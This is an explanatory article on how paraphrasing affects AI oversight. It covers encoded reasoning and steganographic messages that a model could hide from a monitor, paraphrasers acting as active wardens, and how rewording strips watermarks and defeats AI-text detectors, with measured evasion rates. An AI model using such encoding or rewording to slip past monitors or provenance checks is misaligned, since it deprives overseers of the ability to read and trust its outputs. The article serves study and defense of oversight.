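# Paraphrasing as attack and defense in AI oversight

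## How rewording removes a signal from text

Paraphrasing means restating a text in other words while keeping its meaning. This is slow by hand, but a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write more of it, can paraphrase any document in seconds. That speed matters for AI oversight, the work of checking what AI systems learn, read, reason and write, because many of the checks depend on exact wording. A filter may look for phrases from a known dangerous request, or a company may look for a pattern it planted in its own model's text. Rewording can defeat both checks. It can also defeat any code that an AI system might hide in the wording of an ordinary-looking text to pass along something its human readers cannot see.

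A *paraphraser* is a model or program that rewords a text and is meant to keep its meaning. The *overseer* is the developer, platform or outside auditor that runs the checks. Whether a paraphraser helps or hinders the overseer depends largely on where in the process it is used and who uses it.

### From training data to provenance check

The checks form a sequence, called the oversight pipeline, that begins before the model exists. Developers gather training data, much of it from the web, and filter out unwanted material, such as copies of the questions they will later use as tests. A filter that compares exact phrases will miss a document if whoever published it reworded it first. Developers can also reword documents themselves before training on them. Some of the data may be another model's output, and training on such text is called distillation.

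Users write the prompts sent to a finished model, so they can rephrase a forbidden request until a filter no longer detects it. The platform can also paraphrase prompts before they reach the model, to break up strings of characters that an attacker has tuned to make the model misbehave.

Many models write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. A *monitor*, which can be another model or a person, reads traces or answers to catch misbehavior. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, point out that reading traces only works if the trace reflects the reasoning the model relies on. They worry about *encoded reasoning*, in which a model could store a reasoning step in its choice between two phrases that serve the reader equally well, then decode it later in the trace. The developer can stop a model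 partway, reword what it has written so far and let it continue from the new version, repeating this at several points in a long trace if needed.

The same developer, or a platform, can reword the finished output before a user or another AI system receives it. After that, the recipient controls the text.

The last check may come months later, when a teacher or publisher wants to know where a text came from. A *detector* is a program that judges whether an AI wrote the text. Some detectors rely on style alone. Others look for a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that the generating system puts into its text so that someone with the key can recognize it later. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a watermarking scheme as three algorithms: one makes the keys, one answers prompts with marked text, and one takes a text and a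 key and returns yes or no. The paper also mentions that a developer can test scraped web pages for its own watermark, to avoid training a new model on an old model's output. At this stage the overseer controls only the detector. Anyone who holds the text can paraphrase it before the check, and the person under suspicion usually has the most reason to do so.

### Formatting, wording and meaning

Whether paraphrasing removes a hidden signal depends on which aspect of the text carries it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) divide hidden signals into structural (formatting), syntactic (wording) and semantic (meaning) ones.

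Word spacing is a *formatting signal*. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaks from her cabinet in the 1980s, apparently had the government's word processors encode their identity in the spaces between words so that a leaked page could be traced to its source. Retyping the page removes the signal. On a computer, invisible characters can also carry a formatting signal, as can a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one.

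A *wording signal* encodes information in the choice between expressions with the same meaning, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Sentence structure can also encode it, with active voice for one value and passive voice for the other.

For a *meaning signal*, Anderson and Petitcolas suggest a short story in which the towns, in order of appearance, spell out the message. An editor can change every adjective without affecting the towns, but removing them would mean reworking the plot.

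This last case does not depend on how good the paraphraser is, and a few symbols show why. Write *M*(*t*) for the meaning of a text *t*. If the receiver's decoding rule *D* looks only at meaning, then *D*(*t*) = *g*(*M*(*t*)) for some rule *g*. A paraphraser *P* that keeps meaning satisfies *M*(*P*(*t*)) = *M*(*t*). So

*D*(*P*(*t*)) = *g*(*M*(*P*(*t*))) = *g*(*M*(*t*)) = *D*(*t*),

and the receiver reads the same message from the rewrite as from the original. Anwar and colleagues treat this as true by definition: a lossless paraphraser must preserve a meaning signal. Improving the paraphraser makes matters worse for an overseer who wants the signal gone, since a better paraphraser keeps the meaning more faithfully.

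Real paraphrasers lose some of a text's meaning, which may damage a signal carried in the meaning but also damages the honest content. One heavy rewriter that Anwar and colleagues tried changed an applicant's annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the figure, an error of a factor of twelve. It also replaced "full-time" with "permanent", a difference that matters to a lender deciding on a loan. The boundary between wording and meaning is less sharp than the three names suggest, and where it falls depends on the paraphraser. An overseer can also delete or change facts on purpose, but that is editing, and someone then has to decide which facts the reader can do without.

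### Three synonyms, three bits

In the sentence "The big dog began to bark near the gate", three expressions have easy substitutes: "large" for "big", "started" for "began" and "close to" for "near". If each original expression stands for 0 and its substitute for 1, two people who have agreed on this code can use the sentence to send a number from 0 to 7. For example, "The big dog started to bark close to the gate" encodes binary 011, or 3. In general, a writer can send log₂ *N* bits by choosing among *N* equally acceptable versions of a text. Here *N* is 8, so the sentence carries three bits.

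If a paraphraser now chooses between the words in each of the three pairs by tossing a fair coin, each of the eight versions comes out with probability 1/8, whatever the sender wrote. A receiver who finds 110 learns nothing about the hidden message, because 110 was equally likely under every message. Guessing would work just as well, and would be right one time in eight. The *channel capacity*, the average number of hidden bits that reach the receiver under the best possible code, has fallen from three to zero. A paraphraser that always writes "big", "began" and "near" also reduces the capacity to zero, and both methods preserve the news about the dog.

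A paraphraser that changes only some expressions removes less of the signal. Suppose it leaves each expression alone half the time and tosses the coin otherwise. Each bit then comes out wrong with probability 1/4. The capacity per choice is 1 − *H*(1/4), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*). That is about 0.19 bits, or 0.57 for the sentence's three choices. In a longer letter, the sender can repeat one bit across 21 such choices and have the receiver take the majority, which will be right more than 99 times in 100. Length helps watermarks in the same way. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of defenses against hidden messages in AI text, notes that watermarks in word choice can stay detectable after human or machine paraphrasing when there is enough text.

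A sender can also hide a message without a list of synonyms that an overseer might discover. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a word processor that computes one bit from each finished sentence, using a secret key and a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. It beeps when the bit doesn't match the next bit of the message, which happens for about half of the sentences, and the writer rephrases the sentence until it matches. No single word carries the hidden message. The scheme is very fragile, because almost any later change to a sentence has an even chance of flipping its bit.

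### The prisoners' problem and the active warden

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. It conceals the existence of the message, whereas encryption conceals only the content. The field's standard puzzle is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden, Willie, inspects every letter between them and will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they must hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Researchers usually assume that Willie knows the method and lacks only the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

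The story was a cover for arms control, which was then a classified matter. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. The host country had to be able to read every report, and the other side had to be sure that nobody had forged it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained how the protection against forgery leaves room for a hidden message. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same report, the host can decrypt whichever one arrives and find what it expected. The receiver decrypts it too, but also notes which of the two ciphertexts was sent and so gains one bit, just as a choice between "big" and "large" can carry one bit in ordinary text.

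A passive warden only reads messages. In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) used the term *active warden* for one who intervenes to stop hidden messages, and credited Simmons with a similar but unnamed idea. Desmedt's warden stands between sender and receiver and multiplies the numbers they exchange by random numbers, in a way that still lets the receiver verify who sent the message. This scrambles the sender's choices but leaves the message intact, much as the coin-tossing paraphraser does.

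Postal censors had reworded ordinary language this way long before. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Presumably the correspondents had agreed on a meaning for each word.

An active warden can close the channel by replacing every free choice with noise if he understands the traffic as well as the prisoners do and the free choices separate cleanly from the content. Often they do not, and then he can alter the letters only as far as their content allows. If the sender also uses a key to decide which places carry the message, the warden does not know which places to alter. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that in this case he can reduce the flow of hidden bits but not stop it. A paraphraser in an AI system is similarly limited in how much it can change, because the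 text it returns must still be useful.

In the AI version of the problem, a monitor is a passive warden and a paraphraser used by the overseer is an active one. Alice and Bob may be two models that exchange messages, or one model that writes a reasoning trace as Alice and then reads it as Bob. *STEGOGUARD-LM* combines the two kinds of warden: a detector checks each text and determines whether a rewriter should alter it. This leaves most honest text unchanged, but any hidden message that the detector misses also gets through.

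Detecting a hidden signal is hard in reasoning traces. Older methods compare a suspect text with innocent ones, but Anwar and colleagues observe that nobody has a set of traces known to be innocent. They instead compare how much the text helps two models of about equal ability: a receiver that has the code and a sentinel that does not. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain from seeing the text minus the sentinel's. If a trace raises the receiver's accuracy on a task from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. A positive gap means that the text contains something the sentinel cannot use, though the reason may be that the sentinel is the weaker model.

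### Why a watermark is a hidden message

The messages hidden by steganography can be benign. A watermark, for example, contains only the information that a certain system wrote the text. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025), which presents hidden messages designed to survive paraphrasing, treats watermarking as a special case of steganography. Anderson and Petitcolas list copyright marks and serial numbers alongside covert communications among the things people embed.

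Hidden messages and watermarks share more than vocabulary, because each can be built from the other. Lin and colleagues turn a method for hiding messages into a watermark. The model writes its answer in blocks and embeds the message "1" in each. The checker slides a window along a suspect text and returns yes if any stretch decodes. If the hidden message survives a given kind of alteration, so does the watermark. Roger and Greenblatt do the reverse, adapting existing watermarking schemes to carry messages by letting the message determine the pattern. With eight keys, a sender marks the text with key number 5 to send the number 5. The receiver runs the checker with all eight keys and takes the one that scores highest, which yields three bits. This works as long as the checker rarely returns yes for the wrong key, which a watermark's owner needs anyway.

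A paraphraser scrambles free choices of wording regardless of who made them or why, so a technique that lets a watermark survive rewording can do the same for a covert sender's signal. Watermark designers are working hard on such techniques. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) calls resistance to paraphrasing a key aspect of watermarking and describes "semantic" watermarks, which seek that resistance by working on a numerical representation of a sentence's meaning instead of on individual words. This shifts the mark from wording toward meaning, where a faithful paraphraser cannot remove it, and a covert sender can make the same shift.

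Lin and colleagues' construction preserves existing robustness but does not add any. It holds for any specified kind of alteration, but the full watermark they build resists substitutions of individual symbols, a much milder change than free paraphrase. Watermarking and covert messaging also have different requirements. A watermark's owner has to keep false alarms rare, since one may lead to an accusation against an honest writer, while a covert receiver who misreads a text gets a garbled message. The covert sender also has to go unnoticed, because Willie defeats Alice and Bob as soon as he knows that there is a message. A watermark still works when everyone knows about it, until somebody makes it unreadable. A model that hides messages must also encode them using its own abilities, while a watermark's owner can adjust the model's word probabilities from outside.

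## Checking whether a watermark survives rewording

A watermarked model uses certain words more often than chance would predict. A paraphraser replaces some of them, and whether the detector can still find the watermark depends largely on how many remain. Many of the schemes researchers test are variations on the red-green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

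### The red-green score

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The red-green scheme steps in just before the model draws the next token:

1. A function combines a secret key with the preceding token, or several of them, and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
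2. That number divides the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The system adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. The model draws a token, and the process starts again with new lists.

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the lists position by position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key will land on green about γ*T* times in *T* tokens. If the count is *G*, the score is

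*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the watermarked model produced 100, the excess is 50 and *z* is about 8.2. If a paraphraser leaves 30% of the excess, or 15 tokens, *z* drops to about 2.4. This is below the common threshold of 4, so the reworded text passes as unmarked. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this threshold gives about 3.2 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts.

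A longer text can make up for the loss. The excess grows in proportion to *T* and the standard deviation only with √*T*, so the score grows with √*T*. The original wording reaches a score of 4 after 48 tokens, while the reworded text needs about 530. In general, if a share *s* of the excess survives, the detector needs 1/*s*² times as much text, or about 4,800 tokens for *s* = 0.1. At these lengths, the *average* score just reaches the threshold, so about half of the texts still fall short. Catching nine in ten of the reworded texts would take nearly 1,000 tokens.

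The threshold also matters a great deal. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which most of the studies below use, the threshold is about 2.3, and the detector would catch slightly more than half of the reworded 200-token texts. But a university that checks 10,000 honest essays at that rate will wrongly flag about 100 of them. At a threshold of 4, the expected number of wrongly flagged essays falls to 0.3.

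All this arithmetic treats tokens as independent, which they aren't. For example, a text that repeats a phrase may repeat the same green tokens each time. Recent studies therefore tend to set the threshold by running the detector on texts known to be unwatermarked and finding the score that only 1% of them exceed.

### What a designer can change

The watermark's designer chooses how many preceding tokens, *h*, determine the list of green tokens at each position. Replacing one token can change its own color and the lists for the next *h* positions. Suppose a paraphraser keeps each token with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A green token is guaranteed to stay green only if it and the *h* tokens before it all survive, which has probability 0.8 to the power *h* + 1, or 64% for one preceding token and 33% for four. Real paraphrasers change words in clusters, which leaves more runs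 intact than this calculation suggests.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the extreme case, *h* = 0, in which one green list applies everywhere and is itself the secret key. Replacing a word then affects only that word's color. But a fixed list is easier for an outsider to work out from a large collection of the model's text, and anyone who learns it can remove or forge the watermark.

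*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on watermarks, measures this trade-off by comparing lists that depend on one preceding token with lists that depend on three. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, removed the mark and kept acceptable quality in 59% and 63% of texts with one token (for two values of γ) and in 80% with three. An attack that first tries to infer the lists by querying the model succeeded in 42% and 27% of texts with one token and in none with three. These results seem to favor longer contexts against inference attacks and shorter ones against paraphrasing. However, when Li and colleagues used the same inference method to forge marks, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries in every setting, so three tokens did not give much protection against inference attacks overall.

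Watermarks that use a fixed list did not survive rewording especially well. A general-purpose language model removed 75% to 98% of those the detector had caught before the rewrite, compared with 67% to 88% of those whose lists change with the context. When a rewriter replaces most of the words, so few may remain that it hardly matters how far the damage from each replacement spreads.

A second choice is the strength δ, the bonus added to a green word's logit. Suppose a green and a red word are equally likely. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the green word's odds by *e*², or about 7.4, and raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If the red word instead has a probability of 99%, the same bonus raises the green word from 1% to only 7%. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives this as the reason a moderate bonus does little harm. It changes the choice mostly when the words are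 about equally likely, and seldom when the model strongly favors one. For the same reason, a text with few close choices, such as a list of dates, can carry hardly any watermark.

A stronger bonus puts more excess into the text, so more survives rewording, but the writing gets worse. In *DMark*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of quality by perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a text is to another language model. With γ = 0.25 and a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 31.4% of texts at δ = 1, 96.6% at δ = 2 and all of them at δ = 5. Perplexity rose from 2.9 to 4.0, then 10.9. They recommend δ = 2, but with γ = 0.5.

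The third choice is to tie the mark to meaning. In a scheme called SIR, the lists depend on a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning, so a synonym in the previous sentence should leave them nearly unchanged. Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025), in *Signature vs. Substance*, tested SIR and three other watermarks on a small older model. They report the AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one; guessing gives 0.5. SIR had the best AUC before paraphrasing, 0.99, and the worst afterward, 0.64. An ordinary red-green mark went from 0.95 to 0.80. Translating the texts into French and back changed the order again, leaving SIR at 0.67 and the red-green mark at 0.52.

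SIR's weakness makes sense because it is still a wording signal, in the previous section's terms. The text's meaning determines the green list, but detection depends on how often the writer chose words from it. A paraphraser without the key picks green words at about the chance rate, however stable the list is.

Other designs color whole sentences by their meaning. The system drafts a sentence, computes a numerical summary of its meaning, and redrafts until the summary falls in a green region. With γ = 0.25 this takes about four drafts per sentence. A faithful rewording should stay in the same region, provided the paraphraser doesn't split or merge sentences, so a sentence's color is harder to change than a token's. But a 200-token text has only about ten sentences, which leaves far fewer units to count. If all ten are green, the score is 5.5, and if rewording moves three of them into red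 regions, it falls to 3.3.

### Detection rates before and after a rewrite

Three recent watermarks, each for a different kind of model, show what happens in practice. Wu and colleagues' DMark is for diffusion language models, which fill in a text's tokens in any order instead of from left to right. When the model chooses a token, the one before it may not exist yet, so DMark predicts that earlier token. It also favors tokens that would make the following token green.

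*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that anyone can download. A user who runs such a model can leave out a watermarking step that changes logits, so the paper's method, OpenMark, trains the preference for certain words into the model. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) also trains the mark into the model, but its method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, and it marks only a few secret subnetworks. To check a suspect text, the owner runs it through the model to see where the marked subnetworks would have been active, and counts the green tokens there.

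| Study | Text length | Paraphraser | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 200 tokens | GPT-5-nano | 92.0–99.5% | 51.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 tokens | DIPPER, light setting | 92.0–99.5% | 72.6% |
| Xue and colleagues | 200 tokens | Qwen3.5-9B, one pass | 92% | 32% |
| Xue and colleagues | 200 tokens | Qwen3.5-9B, three passes | 92% | 17% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues, OLMoE model | 300 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.3% | 34.9% |
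| te Lintelo and colleagues, DeepSeek model | 300 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6% | 57.0% |

All of these rates are for a false-positive rate of 1%. The range for DMark covers three models and two sets of prompts.

None of the paraphrasers in the table is close to the best model available in 2026, yet a single pass by a small one hid roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the marked texts. A stronger model would not necessarily change more words, but it would probably make fewer mistakes about meaning.

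Rewording also weakens a watermark much more than random edits do. When Wu and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens at random, DMark still detected 88.4% of texts, and it detected 83.6% after they substituted 20%. A paraphraser restructures whole sentences, so fewer pairs of neighboring tokens survive.

Detection after rewording also depends on the false-positive rate. After GPT-5-nano's rewrite, DMark detected 41.0% of texts at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 80.2% at 5%. A platform that only wants to estimate how much of its content comes from AI may be able to accept 5%, since it can subtract the expected false alarms from the total, but a teacher judging one student's work can't make that correction. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can look reassuring even when the detection rate at a strict threshold is low.

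Paraphrasing might also make unmarked text look marked. To check this, te Lintelo and colleagues reworded unmarked text with the same model, and their detector flagged at most 1.1% of it. Even before any rewording, the detector caught only about half of marked texts at 100 tokens, so it misses many short marked messages whether or not an attacker rewords them.

### SynthID-Text and the definition of success

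SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, favors tokens in a different way, by running a tournament. The system draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, and a function of the secret key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a number. In the simplest version the number is 0 or 1. Candidates are paired, and the one with the higher number wins, with ties decided at random. If two different tokens meet, the winner has a 1 with probability 3/4, because it has a 0 only when both do. Winners go on to further rounds with new numbers. The detector recomputes the numbers for the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

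The contest has no effect when both candidates are the same token, so this watermark also needs positions where the model has more than one plausible next token. Its advantage over the red-green scheme is that, with two candidates per pairing, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys.

Li and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text with three language models, using a detector calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate. Before any attack, the detector caught 93% to 99% of texts that continued passages from web pages. Simply asking a language model to rewrite the texts removed 81% to 97% of those detections, a loss similar to that of the other watermarks. Google's own settings and detector may do better than this implementation, which uses a plain average.

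Whether "ordinary rewriting" is the strongest attack depends on the measure of strength. Li and colleagues calculate two rates. The first is the share of previously detected texts that the detector misses after the attack. The second is the share of *all* texts that escape the detector and receive a quality score of at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text.

On SynthID-Text, an attack that edits individual tokens removed 186 of 191 watermarks, against 178 of 192 for the plain rewrite, but only 49 of its successes passed the quality check, compared with 170 for the rewrite. Across all six watermarks in the benchmark, a targeted method called SIRA removed the most watermarks from the web-page texts, but plain rewriting did better once quality counted. The ranking can also change with the quality score required to pass. With SynthID-Text on one of the models,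 SIRA leads plain rewriting by 87% to 85% if texts need a quality score of 3, but trails by 76% to 78% if they need a 4.

The second measure can also mislead. On a different set of prompts, taken from instructions that people wrote for AI assistants, the detector caught only 113 of 200 SynthID-Text passages before rewriting. Rewriting removed 112 of those 113 marks, and 104 of the results passed the quality check. That gives a success rate of 52% of the 200 passages, well below the 85% for web-page text. The rate is lower because nearly half of the texts never had a readable mark to remove, not because the watermark was more robust on this set.

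To be useful to an overseer, a report needs at least the detection rates before and after the attack and the quality of the reworded text. An automatic grade is a weak measure of that quality. Prometheus can give a high grade to a fluent text with a changed fact, and Li and colleagues had no independent human graders.

### The argument that no watermark can be strong

These experiments test particular watermarks against particular paraphrasers, so they leave open whether a future scheme could do better. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no scheme will withstand a determined attacker. The paper calls a watermark *weak* if it survives only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits, and *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. It proves that strong watermarks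 are impossible under two assumptions.

The argument begins with an observation about what the attacker wants. A student with a watermarked essay does not need the same essay in other words. Any essay that would get the same grade will do. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure success by a function *Q*(*x*, *y*), which grades a response *y* to a prompt *x* on a scale from 0 to 1, and allow the meaning to change as long as the grade does not fall. They assume that the attacker has

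- a *quality oracle*, meaning some way to compute *Q*, at least for responses up to the standard of the watermarked model; and
- a *perturbation oracle*, meaning some way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, in sufficient number, can lead from one good response to practically any other.

A series of small changes that each keep a response good can be treated as a walk among all the good responses to a prompt. The second assumption implies that after a manageable number of steps, the text is almost independent of the original response. It is then about as unrelated to the secret key as an essay by someone who never used the model. A detector with a low false-positive rate must rarely flag such an essay, so it must rarely flag the final text. The argument doesn't require the attacker to know the key or even the type of watermark.

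Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2, a small open model. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The theorem's second assumption, that good responses are connected by small steps, is the more doubtful one. A mathematical claim may have two very different proofs, for example, with only invalid proofs in between. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking depends on having many good alternatives, since a prompt with a single right answer leaves no room for a mark. This argument is convincing for marks in word choice, because the attacker can swap one acceptable word for another. It seems less convincing for a mark in a large decision, such as which proof to give,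 though such a mark would carry very few bits.

For the quality oracle, Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that the attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to do the grading. This is plausible for a school essay but less so for a legal brief or a long technical report, where one altered qualification may ruin the text without making it read any worse. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a summary of the work, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) expect both assumptions to become more likely to hold as AI systems improve. They are probably right about the quality oracle, since better models make better graders.

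### What longer texts can recover

The main reply is that most people reword text far less thoroughly than this. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* had people paraphrase watermarked passages by hand. With a threshold of 4, the detector caught almost all of the writers once it had about 800 tokens (500 words) of their work. It caught two of them after only about 250 tokens. The one real exception was a strong paraphraser who had not submitted enough text for a conclusive result.

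A rough calculation suggests how far length would help against a language model. If scores follow a bell curve of constant width, a detection rate of 92% at a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to an average score of about 3.7. The 32% that Xue and colleagues found after one rewrite corresponds to about 1.9, and the 17% after three rewrites to about 1.4. So about half of the signal survived one rewrite, and a little over a third survived three. By the 1/*s*² rule, OpenMark would need about 800 tokens to get back to 92% after one rewrite and 1,500 after three, both ordinary lengths for an essay. This estimate is only an indication, because it ignores that some texts carry a much weaker mark than others.

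The reply and the theorem are compatible. Longer text helps as long as some fixed share of the excess survives in every stretch of it. The walk in Zhang and colleagues' argument drives that share to zero, and then no amount of text is enough. In practice, the outcome depends on how much effort the person holding the text will put in and how much damage to it they will accept. Someone also has to check the result, since the rewriter turned an applicant's annual expenses into monthly ones.

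Zhang and colleagues themselves think weak watermarks are worth having. A weak mark can keep a model's output out of training data, trace an unaltered document to its source, and make cheating or mass misinformation harder. These uses all involve many people who copy text without changing it. A provider can also recognize its model's writing without a watermark by storing outputs and comparing suspect texts with them, and some detectors work on unmarked text. If another model trains on watermarked text, the mark can carry over to that model.

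### Deployed watermarks and European rules

Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that the company announced that its models released after August 2, 2026 carry the mark, and that by November 8 it listed two older models as marked too. Anthropic has not disclosed the settings, and Desyatirikov had no access to its detection service, which an outsider would need to measure how well the mark survives rewording.

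Desyatirikov tested the more basic question of whether someone without the key can detect the watermark. In the test, the model has to reproduce a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. If a keyed watermark is active, the digits should affect which word the model tends to choose. A published version of the test, run in ten initial configurations, found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned version found a clear shift in Fable and none in two models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result counts as inconclusive. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the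 likelier explanation.

The early failures may have occurred because text copied from the prompt carried no watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred. In an experiment on an open model, Desyatirikov made the system count the user's prompt as text that had already occurred, and the test stopped working because whatever the model copied from the prompt was unmarked. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude does this. If it does, a user who asks for a light edit of their own draft would get back text marked only around the changes.

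The marking duty in the European Union's AI Act began to apply to new systems on August 2, 2026. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act does not prescribe watermarks or set a detection rate, and its preamble also mentions metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints. The qualification about feasibility matters a lot for text, because one pass through a small language model often hides even a state-of-the-art watermark.

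Under a separate rule, those who use such systems must disclose when text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission organized a voluntary code of practice to spell out the marking duty. Its first draft, from December 2025, says that no single technique is sufficient. It asks providers to combine several, such as signed metadata and a watermark within the content, and optionally stored records, and to offer a free way to check whether content came from their systems. Combining techniques helps less with text than with images. Metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. The provider then has to rely on a watermark in the wording or on its records.

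Article 50 exempts systems that assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A company that sells a paraphraser could arguably claim this exemption, since the product is designed to preserve meaning. Its output would then need no mark, even when the rewrite has removed another provider's mark.

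## Recognizing AI-written text after it has been reworded

A detector with no watermark to look for has to rely on the writing itself. It measures some of the ways language models' writing differs, on average, from people's. A paraphraser can remove these differences, but most paraphrasers are language models too, and their writing has its own patterns. Whether a reworded text still looks AI-written depends on what the detector measures and how the paraphraser chooses words.

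### Predictable words and learned styles

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, which assigns each token a probability. A token with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a token with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits and one with probability 1/64 carries 6. AI-written text has a low average because it consists mostly of tokens to which language models assign high probabilities. Suppose an AI-written text averages 2 bits per token, and someone replaces 20 of every 100 tokens with synonyms that carry 6 bits each. The average rises to 2.8 bits, which could put the text within the human range.

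Raw predictability also depends on the topic, so newer detectors measure it relative to a baseline. DetectGPT changes a few words at a time and checks how far the text's probability drops. The drop tends to be larger for AI text, because its words were already close to the model's most probable choices. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure from a single pass through the model. Binoculars measures how improbable the text is under one model, then compares that with how improbable a second model's predictions for the same text are under the first model.

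The other family consists of trained classifiers, which learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing. GPTZero and Pangram are commercial classifiers. RADAR, an open one, was trained against a paraphraser to recognize reworded text.

Shill and Nandi (2026) tested both families of detectors in *Attacking Only Half the Data* by replacing about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 69% to 22%. RADAR was much weaker to begin with, but its rate fell only from 24% to 16%. It seems to rely more on style than on the probability of individual words.

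Unlike a list of synonyms, a language model that paraphrases tends to replace one likely word with another, so the result can remain predictable. The model can also make human writing more predictable. When Shill and Nandi ran human texts through DIPPER, the texts' scores moved toward the AI side.

### Searching the provider's records

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced the paraphrasing model DIPPER in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, which made paraphrasing a standard test for detectors. They trained DIPPER on pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT recognized 70.3% of texts by GPT-2, a small early model, but only 4.6% after DIPPER had reworded them. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and that of OpenAI's own classifier fell from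 21.6% to 14.8%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Even without paraphrasing, DetectGPT recognized only 14.3% of texts by a larger model, OPT-13B.

Krishna and colleagues proposed searching for a text's source instead of judging its style. The provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspect text, the provider finds the most similar stored output and attributes the text to its model if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase should still resemble its source because it keeps the meaning.

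The researchers measured similarity in two ways, using either a numerical summary of meaning or BM25, an older search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. With 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2, BM25 recognized 97.8% of heavily reworded ones, compared with 87.7% for the summary of meaning. BM25 probably did better because a faithful paraphrase has to keep names and technical terms.

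With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on old books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. With one million outputs, the Wikipedia figure was 90.0%. Every submitted human text is compared with every stored output, so the risk of an accidental match grows as more outputs are stored. If the comparisons were independent, keeping false positives to 1% with 15 million outputs would allow one error in about 1.5 billion comparisons. 15 million is small for a popular service, which may answer millions of queries a day. The search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens, and its detection rate leveled off at around 50 tokens.

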